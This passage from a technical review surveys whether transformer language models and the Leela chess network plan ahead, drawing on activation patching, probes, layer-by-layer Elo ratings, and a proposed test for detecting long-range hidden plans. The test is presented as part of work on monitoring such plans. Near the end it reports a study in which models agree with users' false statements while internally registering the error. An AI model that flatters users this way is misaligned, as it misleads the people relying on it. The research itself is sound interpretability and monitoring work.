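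In that model, setting the planning features at "is", such as those for "accountant", to zero lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five raised it on examples that the model had got wrong, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also responded to these changes, so they had a usable mechanism that often did not activate.

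The small models failed even though they could produce the right answer. On a similar task with "is" and "are", they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", where the number is right but the verb is wrong. In Spanish, few planning features were active and changing them had little effect, but in ten Chinese sentences, swapping the features that represented the upcoming noun changed the measure word before it up to 52 percent of the time.

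Couplets gave much weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted the rhyme features from another couplet. The two largest models then ended on the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with roughly 60 percent for ordinary rhyming. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme more likely. With steering still on, a model was as likely to end on the new rhyme after the words of its original line as after the words it had written under steering.

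The circuit they traced explains why. The models wrote most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near its end, features that mark an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line, and the models carried over the rhyme sound at that point. When the researchers amplified these features early, the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some circuits did contain a feature for a specific word, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer ordinary story text, at most 10 percent of outputs were coherent, contained the word and had adapted the words before it.

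They also tested some of the better probing evidence for late-layer strategy, Dong and colleagues' finding that probes at the end of a prompt can predict which animal will appear in the story. They took two prompts that led to different animals and copied the last token's state at every layer from the second prompt into the first. The second prompt's animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time in all the models tested, and in most cases the animal did not change at all. The patch covered the late layers, so whatever the probe read there had little influence on the choice of animal. That choice could still have depended on other positions in the prompt.

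### Patching the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) combined probes with activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict a couplet's rhyme word from the state at the line break, on average eight tokens ahead. Control probes trained on continuations of general text did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequency, at any layer. The couplet probes did far better, so ordinary text does not produce this signal by itself. A couplet probe could still succeed because the state at the line break encodes the sound of the word before it, whether or not the model uses that sound later.

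For the patching, they took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They saved a state from one line (the donor), inserted it at the same layer and token in the other, and checked whether the second line the model wrote now rhymed with the donor's last word. Inserting zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence almost never produced that rhyme. The table gives the success rates for replacing the state at every layer of one token.

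| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching the line break succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had a strong probe signal at the line break but hardly used it, and continued to rely on the last word.

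Gemma-3-27B worked differently. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word's influence fell sharply around layer 30 of 62 while the line break's influence rose. The success rate at the line break peaked at 0.63 in layer 33. With only five pairs of lines, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 0.78, but influence shifted from the last word to the line break in every pair.

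The researchers found that five attention heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, carried the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Three of the five put at least 95 percent of their attention on the rhyme word when the model processed the line break. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. To test the five together, the researchers first changed only the rhyme word's state and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run, which produced the donor's rhyme 57 percent of the time, or 90 percent of the full patch's effect. Patching five randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching feed-forward components.

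### Why the studies seem to disagree

Researchers found planning in all 23 models in one set, little planning in Qwen-3's couplets, and an effect from intervening at the line break in only one of 14 models. Much of this disagreement comes from where they intervened. Maar and colleagues reported results for each model's best position, which was usually the last word. At the line break, they too found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2.

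The line break is a better place to test for a plan than the last word of the first line. That word is already in the text, so changing its state from "pain" to "light" is much like editing the prompt. The second line would end on the new rhyme even if the model only retrieved the rhyme from the first line at the final token. The line break has no sound to copy, so a successful change there shows that the model has stored something about the rhyme in a second place. Evidence of backward planning would also have to come from the words between the line break and the final rhyme.

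Gemma3 27B does not need the line break to plan. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word, the model could still plan well using the other. When they blocked both, it could not complete the task well. A patch at one of the two tokens therefore competes with the original information at the other, which may be why patching at the line break succeeds less than 100 percent of the time.

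*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how much the position of the intervention matters. The paper first presented its results on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Claude finding, but a correction in July explained that intervening at the line break has no effect in either model. The intervention worked at the last token of prompts that already contained every word but the rhyme. The rhyme is then the next token, so changing it there is refinement of the next-token prediction.

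Differing definitions explain more of the disagreement. Both of the larger couplet studies tested whether the second line leads towards its rhyme, but they did so differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a slight bias towards the rhyme in the second line's wording. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, and strong steering towards the new rhyme could hide a slight bias. The models' second lines may well favour the rhyme a little without the model building the whole line around it. For stories, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a future event can be decoded from whether steering changes it.

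The choice between steering and patching matters less. A steering vector is an average over many lines and exceeds the natural difference by half, while a patch inserts a single state that the model produced. When Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering vectors, the success rate at Gemma-3-27B's line break rose to between 0.85 and 0.95, but there was still no effect at the line break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

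### How deep the effective layers are

The late layers begin about 67 percent of the way through the model. Layer numbers in the table may be off by one, because some researchers count from zero.

| Study and model | Token changed | Layers where it worked | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Reported by token | Not given |
| Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, code | Earlier tokens | 0 in two programs, 17 of 26 in a third | 0% and 65% |
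| Maar and colleagues, all 23 models | Last word | Earlier layers | Varies |
| Maar and colleagues, Gemma2 9B | Line break | 27 of 42 | 64% |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | "is"; end of first line | Any layer with a relevant feature | Not separated |
| Ma and Rui, Gemma-3-27B, patching | Line break | From about 30 of 62, peak at 33 | 48%, peak at 53% |
| Ma and Rui, Gemma-3-27B, steering | Line break | 30 to 40 of 62 | 48–65% |
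| Jacopin, Gemma 2 2B | Token before the rhyme | 16 to 25 of 26, strongest at 16 | 62% to the final layer |

The clearest stored plans are at the line break, and they respond to changes made roughly half to two-thirds of the way up the layers. In Gemma-3-27B, the heads that write the plan are 45 to 48 percent of the way up, so many layers at every later position can still read it, as the architecture would lead one to expect. The last row is different because the changed token comes directly before the rhyme, so a change at even the final layer can alter the outcome.

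The late layers contribute at the later positions, where the model turns the plan into words. Maar and colleagues traced this in Gemma2 9B. After "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model favoured "every trick" and the steered one "sun and rain". They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 with those from the steered run. Across four couplets, this recovered 59 to 93 percent of the change in scores that steering had caused. The heads attended to the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but affected the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end. Feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then converted the heads' output into specific words.

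All of these layers lie between about 71 and 93 percent of the way up. In question answering, the most important head was in layer 39 of 42. So in this model, late layers use a goal that the text has not yet reached to choose the current token, applying a plan that other layers stored. Jacopin also found that Gemma 2 2B produced no rhymes in ten couplets without its last four layers. This is consistent with late layers applying the plan, but ten couplets are too few to rule out a true rhyme rate of up to 26 percent.

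### What a patch at a late layer brings with it

Suppose a patch at 80 percent of the depth changes the rhyme. That doesn't show that a late layer made the plan, because the patch also replaces everything the layers below have written. Let $h^l$ be the normal state after layer $l$ at the patched token, $u^j$ what layer $j$ adds, and primes mark the donor run. For any lower layer $k$, the patch makes this change:

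$$h'^{\,l} - h^l = \big(h'^{\,k} - h^k\big) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{l}\big(u'^{\,j} - u^j\big)$$

The first term was already present at layer $k$, and the layers above $k$ contribute only the sum. If $k$ is the last layer before the late layers, the first term alone could account for a successful patch.

A patch can work best at a layer that didn't compute the information it changes. Gemma-3-27B is a mild example. The best single layer to patch was 33, but attention heads in layers 28 and 30 had written most of the information that made the patch work. The problem is more serious in the last-word results. Ma and Rui describe patching at the last word in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B as effective at every layer. A late patch there replaces "fright" with "fear", but that information entered the stream with the token itself, so the patch's success doesn't show that a late layer computed anything. The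 description also can't be true of the final layer, because later positions have no access to its output at that token.

A failed patch near the top can also mislead. The line break might hold a complete plan at 90 percent of the depth, but the layers that use it at later positions may lie below the patch, where they read the original state. The patch would then fail just as it would if the plan had been erased.

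Swapping the two terms separately solves this. The experimenter sets the state after layer $k$ to its normal or donor value, then makes the layers above $k$ add what they added in either the normal run or the donor run, which gives four combinations.

The toy model in which layer 2 stored 4 for "pilot" or −4 for "baker" shows how to read them. Suppose layer 3 now also adds half of the stored number, as a late layer might when it strengthens an existing signal. The normal run stores "pilot", and the donor run stores "baker".

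| State after layer 2 | What layer 3 adds | Stored number after layer 3 | Score of "pilot" minus score of "baker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 | 8.3 |
| Normal | Donor | 2 | 6.8 |
| Donor | Normal | −2 | −6.8 |
| Donor | Donor | −6 | −8.3 |

An ordinary patch after layer 3 switches the noun completely to "baker" (last row). Swapping only what layer 3 itself adds (second row) lowers the difference by 1.5 and leaves "pilot" well ahead. If layer 3 had added nothing to the stored number, as in the original toy model, this swap would have had no effect, but the ordinary patch would still have switched the noun.

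The second row also shows that the late layers' addition can have an effect even when those layers didn't form a plan. Layer 3 passes on some information about the noun, but it only repeats what layer 2 had written. To conclude that the late layers formed a plan, the experimenter needs a large effect from swapping their additions and little or no effect from swapping the state below them. The lower swap should cover every prompt token, because a late layer at the line break may have only fetched the rhyme from the last word.

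None of these studies separated the last third of the layers in this way, but Gemma-3-27B would be a good place to start. With $k$ at 41, the experimenter would replace what layers 42 to 62 add at the line break with what they add there for a donor line with a different rhyme. The second line's words would stay fixed, and the line would be one that could end in either rhyme. The experimenter would then compare the total probability of each rhyme family at the final word. Repeating the swap with a donor line that has a different last word but the same rhyme would show how much the unfamiliar mixture of states disturbs the model by itself.

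Replacing the line break's state at all 62 layers produced the donor's rhyme 67 percent of the time, and replacing it at layer 33 alone did so 63 percent of the time. The difference is well within the uncertainty, so this early evidence suggests that the late layers at that token add little about the rhyme beyond what follows from the state halfway up.

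## A check against chess, where the right move is known

When a patch at a couplet's line break has no effect, researchers cannot tell whether the model has no plan or stores one elsewhere. Chess puzzles reduce this uncertainty. Each has one clearly winning first move and a known best sequence after it, so researchers know which output is correct and which future moves to look for in the network.

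Most of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers switch off the search and study the network's policy, the probabilities it gives to all legal moves after one pass through its layers. The most studied version is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so researchers can trace a feature's activity to particular squares (*Chessformer*, 2026).

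### How Leela differs from a language model

Attention in Leela runs in every direction, so each square can read from all the others at every layer. After the last layer, the network turns the final state of each square $i$ into two vectors, $s_i$ for moves that start there and $t_i$ for moves that end there. Leaving out pawn promotions, the score of a move from square $i$ to square $j$ is

$$s_i \cdot t_j$$

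Leela uses the final states of all 64 squares, so whatever a late layer computes on any square can still affect the move. The wiring limit on a language model's late layers therefore does not apply to Leela.

Leela, however, keeps none of its hidden states between moves. After the opponent replies, it starts again from the new board and the seven previous board positions. Tests on Leela can therefore show whether late layers form a plan or apply one, but not whether they pass one on to later outputs.

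### Evidence of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela represents the third move of the best line, which is the player's own follow-up after the opponent's reply. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. From 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

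For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied Leela's activations for one square at one layer from the altered board's run into the normal run. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. In later layers, patching the square where the first move lands had the largest effect.

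A single attention head in layer 12 seems to carry much of the information between those two squares. Jenner and colleagues set one of its attention weights to zero, the one that lets information move from the third move's destination to the first's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe they trained to find the third move's destination reached 92 percent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

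Leela's last third is layers 10 to 14, counting from 0. The third move's square still has a large effect in layers 10 and 11, and the head that moves the information is in layer 12, so the late layers of this network take part in look-ahead.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves, and the strength of these signs varied a lot with the type of puzzle. When a puzzle had two good lines, disturbing the third move of one often made Leela more likely to start the other, so the network seems to compare alternatives. The probes' accuracy on future moves dropped sharply at the last layer, probably because the network has to output only the next move. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, although patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. Probing and patching can therefore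 give different results even when the researcher knows the right answer.

Neither project shows that Leela runs anything like a search algorithm. Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results, since a network that recognised many three-move patterns would also need to represent where the third move lands. Jenner and colleagues chose unusually hard puzzles, so their results are weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

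### Playing strength by layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the same network. Leela rescales its residual stream after every addition, so they zeroed everything the later layers add but kept the rescaling steps. They fed the states of all 64 squares to the usual output stage. The lens therefore covers every state that contributes to the output, whereas in a language model it reads one position at a time.

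This gives a complete chess player at each layer. These players competed against each other from 200 standard openings, always choosing their top-ranked move, and the results gave each one an Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

| Layer read | Elo | Layer read | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 7 | 1028 |
| 0 | 609 | 8 | 1030 |
| 1 | 655 | 9 | 1055 |
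| 2 | 730 | 10 | 1082 |
| 3 | 832 | 11 | 1117 |
| 4 | 908 | 12 | 1356 |
| 5 | 993 | 13 | 1670 |
| 6 | 997 | 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 of the 1,917 points gained from input to output, and the final layer alone adds 598. Layers 6 to 11 together add 124. The ratings of bots that played each layer's moves on Lichess also rose most steeply over the last layers.

The late layers achieve this by reordering the moves rather than by becoming surer of an existing guess. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking, using Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the correlation was negative in the early layers, stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. The entropy of the probabilities, which measures how widely they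 are spread, hardly changed. If the layers had gradually sharpened an existing guess, the order would have settled early and the probability would then have concentrated on the leading moves.

In one puzzle, Black wins by checking with a knight on g3, which a pawn must capture, and then mating with a rook on h6. At layer 9, the lens gives 49 percent to a losing queen check and 19 percent to the knight move. At layer 12, it gives 52 percent to the rook move to h6, which is the mating move played too soon. The knight move leads with 49 percent at layer 13 and reaches 88 percent in the output.

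Some of the late rise in strength may come from the lens. At layer 10, information about the third move already has a large effect on the output, but a player using the moves read from that layer is rated only 1082. A layer may therefore have computed more than its reading shows. A tuned lens might give stronger readings, but its training would penalise the disagreements with the final output that the researchers wanted to study.

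### Solutions found and then overruled

Sandmann and colleagues found many of what they call forgotten puzzles, in which the correct first move ranked highest at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line after the first move.

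In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3 percent of these puzzles the network played a quiet move instead.

The final layer causes much of this forgetting. The correct move ranks top in 43.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles at layer 13 and in 63.4 percent after the attention part of layer 14. After the feed-forward part the figure is zero, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the model's final output is wrong. So the last attention step tends to favor the correct move, and the last feed-forward step then removes it from the top rank. In the rest of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move had already lost the top rank before the feed-forward step.

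Looking only at forgotten puzzles would make the final layer seem purely harmful. The study therefore compared them with solved puzzles and with the training target, the distribution of moves that Leela's own search would have produced for the network to imitate.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move ranks top at layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Median probability of correct move, layer 13 | 0.262 | 0.469 |
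| Median probability of correct move, output | 0.159 | 0.795 |
| Mean probability of correct move, training target | 0.931 | 0.953 |

These percentages mean that the final layer replaced about 3,800 correct choices with wrong ones and corrected about 5,500 wrong ones. The last row rules out the explanation that training rewards the quiet moves in these positions, because if such positions had come up in training, the target would have strongly favoured the solution. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network learned a general preference for safe play that is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles.

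With so many layers and such unstable rankings, a correct move could sometimes rank first by luck. To check for look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an outsized effect, and probes read that move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. They then took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move led at layer 13. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of them when they zeroed the single attention weight in layer 12, and in 9.8 percent when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Information can also travel by other routes, so 29.9 percent is a lower bound on the share that depended on look-ahead, but many of the intermediate solutions may not have.

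### Steering against safe play

To test the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues needed a measure of safety. They took formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with hand-written rules for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature $c$, a board $s$ and the board $s_m$ after move $m$, a layer's preference is the average change it would cause:

$$\Delta c_l = \sum_m \pi_l(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

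$\pi_l(m)$ is the probability that layer $l$ gives to move $m$. If a layer gives 0.7 to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to one that lowers it by 20, its preference for king safety is $7 - 6 = 1$. By this measure, preference in the late layers shifted from attack towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

For each preference, they next calculated the direction in the residual stream that would most increase it in the full network, averaged over ordinary games. Pushing the state after layer 13 against the direction for reducing the opponent's threats worked best. It recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, with 519 newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Random pushes of the same size had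 much less effect.

This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the 71.7 percent figure doesn't measure the share of failures that this preference explains. The push was half as long as a typical state, and puzzles reward bold moves. In the general set, the network with the push solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved, so some of the benefit must come from making the network bolder.

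Steering also doesn't show where the override happens. Steering the model after layer 2 towards attacking the opponent's king worked almost as well, raising the solve rate to 92.1 percent. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the intermediate readings barely changed and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer, so the early intervention had mostly weakened a late step.

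Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar failure in a newer Leela network. It gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 percent, less than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture, and they traced this to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern. The example is a single position, but they found it with a different method. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, although they ran the causal tests on only one.

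### What an override means for other tests

A layer can override a solution without forming or carrying a plan. In the strict sense it is refining the output, since it changes only the probabilities of the current move. But refinement suggests a guess that keeps improving, and here the last layer replaces a good answer with a worse one. The choice between planning and refinement leaves out this possibility.

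A probe or patch may find a real plan in the middle layers that the output doesn't follow, so a wrong or unplanned output doesn't show that the network had no plan. When swapping a suspected plan fails to change the text, an experimenter should check whether the swap changed the readings just before the last layers. On tasks with known answers, it also helps to count changes towards the right answer separately from changes away from it, because the flip rate combines them.

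### Higher skill settings move the work deeper

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) tested whether the important layers stay in the same place when the network plays better. Litman used Maia-3, a separate network that imitates human players. One of its inputs is an Elo rating, so Litman could raise the skill level from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. The version tested has 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each.

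Litman removed each head in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The causal centre is the average layer number, weighted by these changes, like the depth score that Csordás and colleagues calculated for Llama.

For forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, the centre moved deeper with each increase in skill. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knights and 0.52 to 0.55 for pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount throughout, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four to eight times stronger on knight forks and eventually accounted for 30 percent of the total effect.

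For rook forks, the centre moved deeper, from 3.13 to 3.63, but stayed near the middle of the network. The shift doesn't seem to track look-ahead, since the centre also moved deeper for quiet moves and outright blunders, though by less, and it moved no more for puzzles with mate in three moves than for those with mate in one. Sacrifices shifted it no more than the best alternative move in the same position. Litman measured only attention heads, so an override in a feed-forward part, like the one in Leela, would not appear in these figures. More generally, a map of important layers made under one setting may not hold under another.

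### What should not carry over to language models

Leela's late look-ahead is not evidence that late layers in a language model hold long-range plans. Leela uses the third move only to choose the first, in the same forward pass, but a language model has to keep a plan available to later positions. The steep rise in Elo doesn't generalize to language models either, because they can spread a hard problem over many tokens, while Leela must finish all its work on a move in 15 layers.

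Litman's result also concerns a special skill input, and nobody has shown that prompting a language model for better work has the same effect. Csordás and colleagues found that harder problems did not shift Llama's computation to later layers, but the difficulty of a problem is a different variable from the skill requested.

Overrides do occur in some language models, but their location and size may differ. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of chess, Leela's unusual rescaling and transformers in general. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied models that agree with a user's false statement. Switching off a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false statements from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts. The model could therefore register an error and still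 agree. But in a logit-lens check of three models, the excess signal in the middle layers, which would indicate a late override, fell from 127 percent in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B.

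## Designing a test for plans that span hundreds of tokens

In the couplet experiments, the planned word came about eight tokens after the line break. A strategy worth monitoring for might have to last for hundreds of tokens, and none of the interventions described so far covers that distance. Three recent projects looked for longer planning horizons, but they only read hidden states without changing them.

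### What the long-range measurements found

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states during a model's written reasoning predict its final answer. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes one hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own unembedding. They trained probes for every layer to predict the final answer, the total length of the reasoning and each of the next eight tokens. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on those tasks with reinforcement learning.

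In one task, Parity, the model has to determine whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a string. After the smaller model had dealt with the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, when guessing would give 0.50. After the last digit, the probability jumped to 0.97. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The whole string is in the prompt, so a model could have worked out the answer at the start.

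These results come from late layers, three-quarters of the way up each model (layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in the smaller model). They are good evidence that those layers don't represent the answer to such a problem long before the written reasoning reaches it. But Qwen3-32B scores only 47 percent on Parity when it has to answer without reasoning, so it probably had no answer to represent that early. It could still have represented a method (go through the digits, keep count, report the result) the whole time, and a probe for the answer would not have found it.

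On common-sense questions, the probe did better than chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a rough impression of the question, because the probe's early predictions were less accurate than the same model's direct answers without reasoning. The probe also predicted the length of the reasoning well on Parity, but the visible text explains this, since longer strings take longer to count. It did badly on a graph task where that length depends on the route between two points rather than the size of the input.

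Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) avoided such probes because a probe's error depends partly on how much its target varies. For example, a probe can predict a constant perfectly from a state that contains no information about it. They trained small models from scratch and compressed all the hidden states of a prompt into one of 256 codes, and the final-layer state at each later token into one of 64. They then measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

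On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. It stayed high when the model had to find a path through a graph. In the shorter version of that task, it was higher for the second unknown point than for the first. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy. When a model trained in the ordinary way took one correct path, its prompt states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with the decoy. In the longer version, the ratio was 1.45.

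Both results have a simpler explanation than the model weighing alternatives. Its state could merely mark the points directly connected to the goal. The prompt lists every connection in the graph, and only the correct paths have such a point, so these marks would produce both results without representing a route. The method also can't single out the late layers, because the prompt code pools all layers below the last, or every third layer in the longer version. In a separate measurement on web text with an eight-layer model, the top layers shared the most information with upcoming predictions, but those predictions were themselves final-layer states, which favours the layers most similar to them.

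The longest horizon so far comes from coding agents, models that edit a program over many steps and run its tests. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps and 36,000 tokens. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later. They scored the probes by the probability of ranking a passing case above a failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows approximate scores for one of their two models, Laguna-XS.2, at its best layer.

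| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The test covered layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40 of 40. Accuracy for the current program usually peaked at an intermediate layer and dropped at the final one. In the other model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on SWE-Bench-Verified was 0.82 at layer 21, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at the final layer.

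Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, and no task appeared in both the training and test data. Despite these precautions, the probe may have been detecting how hard the task was. An easy task makes success likelier at any distance, which would also explain why the scores level off above 0.5. The probe may also have been detecting the current state of the program. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run has only two edits, so the label 25 steps ahead is often the same as the present one. Silva and colleagues ran each task up to ten times, so they could check both explanations by comparing runs of the same task at points where the label is about to change. They acknowledge that their probes don't show that the agent uses the information.

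### One task with two goals

An intervention can avoid these problems if the two runs it compares are equally difficult and have nearly the same text. For example, the prompt could be "Write a mystery in which whoever left last stole the spoon. The gardener left at 7 and the cook left at 9. Keep the thief's name for the end." The thief is the cook, but changing the 9 to a 5 makes it the gardener. Both suspects appear in both prompts, and every token keeps its position. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) also uses paired prompts. Every value in them is a single token, so the two versions align token by token and stored states can be copied from one run to the other.

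The experimenter first asks the model directly who the thief is and drops any pair it gets wrong, because a model can't hold a goal it hasn't worked out, as the Parity results show. The experimenter must also turn off written reasoning, since the model would name the thief in it.

The model then writes about 300 tokens of story. The experimenter cuts the story there, adds "On the windowsill she found a trace of" and compares the probabilities of "flour", which points to the cook, and "mud", which points to the gardener:

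$$D = \ln \frac{P(\text{flour})}{P(\text{mud})}$$

Every run uses the same story, so differences in the sampled tokens cannot explain the effect. But a story written from a prompt that points to the cook may already contain hints. To screen for them, the experimenter changes the 9 to a 7, so that the suspects leave together, and keeps only stories for which $D$ is then close to zero. Half of the stories should come from each version of the prompt. Each story should include several clue sentences, at distances of perhaps 50, 150 and 300 tokens, to show whether the effect fades with distance.

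### Swapping what the late layers store

The experimenter next chooses where to intervene. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that information about an upcoming paragraph appears abruptly at the paragraph break, so the end of the prompt is a natural candidate, but starting with every prompt token after the changed digit is safer. The experimenter also stops all story positions from attending to the digit itself, so that any difference between the two versions can reach the story only through the states at the chosen tokens.

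Suppose the model has 60 layers, so that the late layers are 41 to 60. Call the two runs C (cook) and G (gardener). As in the separation of a late layer's own addition from the state below it, the experimenter keeps run C's state after layer 40 and adds what the late layers added in run G:

$$\tilde h_t^{\,j} = h_{C,t}^{40} + \sum_{i=41}^{j} u_{G,t}^{i} \qquad \text{for } 41 \le j \le 59$$

Layer $j+1$ then computes its keys and values at the chosen tokens from $\tilde h_t^{\,j}$. This changes the keys and values in layers 42 to 60 but not those in layers 1 to 41. The model processes the story positions normally, using this mix of changed and unchanged keys and values. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) proves that a change to prompt states after the final layer can affect only the prediction of the first token after the prompt. Swapping only layer 60's addition must therefore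 leave $D$ unchanged, which is a useful check on the code.

The early swap does the opposite, taking the states up to layer 40 from run G and the late additions from run C. It changes keys and values in 59 layers, compared with 19 for the late swap, so the early layers have an advantage from the architecture alone. A second version of the early swap, limited to the same 19 layers, makes the comparison fairer.

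The boundary at layer 40 is also somewhat arbitrary. *ParaScopes* places most of the paragraph information at 60 to 80 percent of the depth, which would be layers 36 to 48 here. Repeating the test with the boundary at layer 36 and then at layer 48 would be sensible.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the results below are invented. The probabilities count only "flour" and "mud", so they add up to 1.

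| States up to layer 40 | Additions of layers 41–60 | Probability of "flour" | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Cook | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Cook | Gardener | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| Gardener | Cook | 0.17 | −1.6 |
| Gardener | Gardener | 0.10 | −2.2 |

Swapping everything changes $D$ by 4.4. The late swap alone changes it by 0.4 (9 percent of that), and the early swap alone by 3.8 (86 percent).

Two controls show how much of the 0.4 drop in $D$ comes from disturbing the model. The first adds random vectors to the late additions, with the same lengths as the real differences between the runs, much as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz matched the length of their random states. The second takes the late additions from a run in which the cook left at 8 instead of 9. This changes the digit but not the thief, so the mixture is about as unfamiliar to the model as in the real swap. If each control lowers $D$ by 0.1, the late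 layers' own effect is 0.3, or 7 percent.

In this example, the lower layers stored nearly all the information needed for the story, and the late layers added a little more, perhaps a stronger copy of the same information. If the second row had been −1.5 and the third 1.9, the plan would have come from the late layers.

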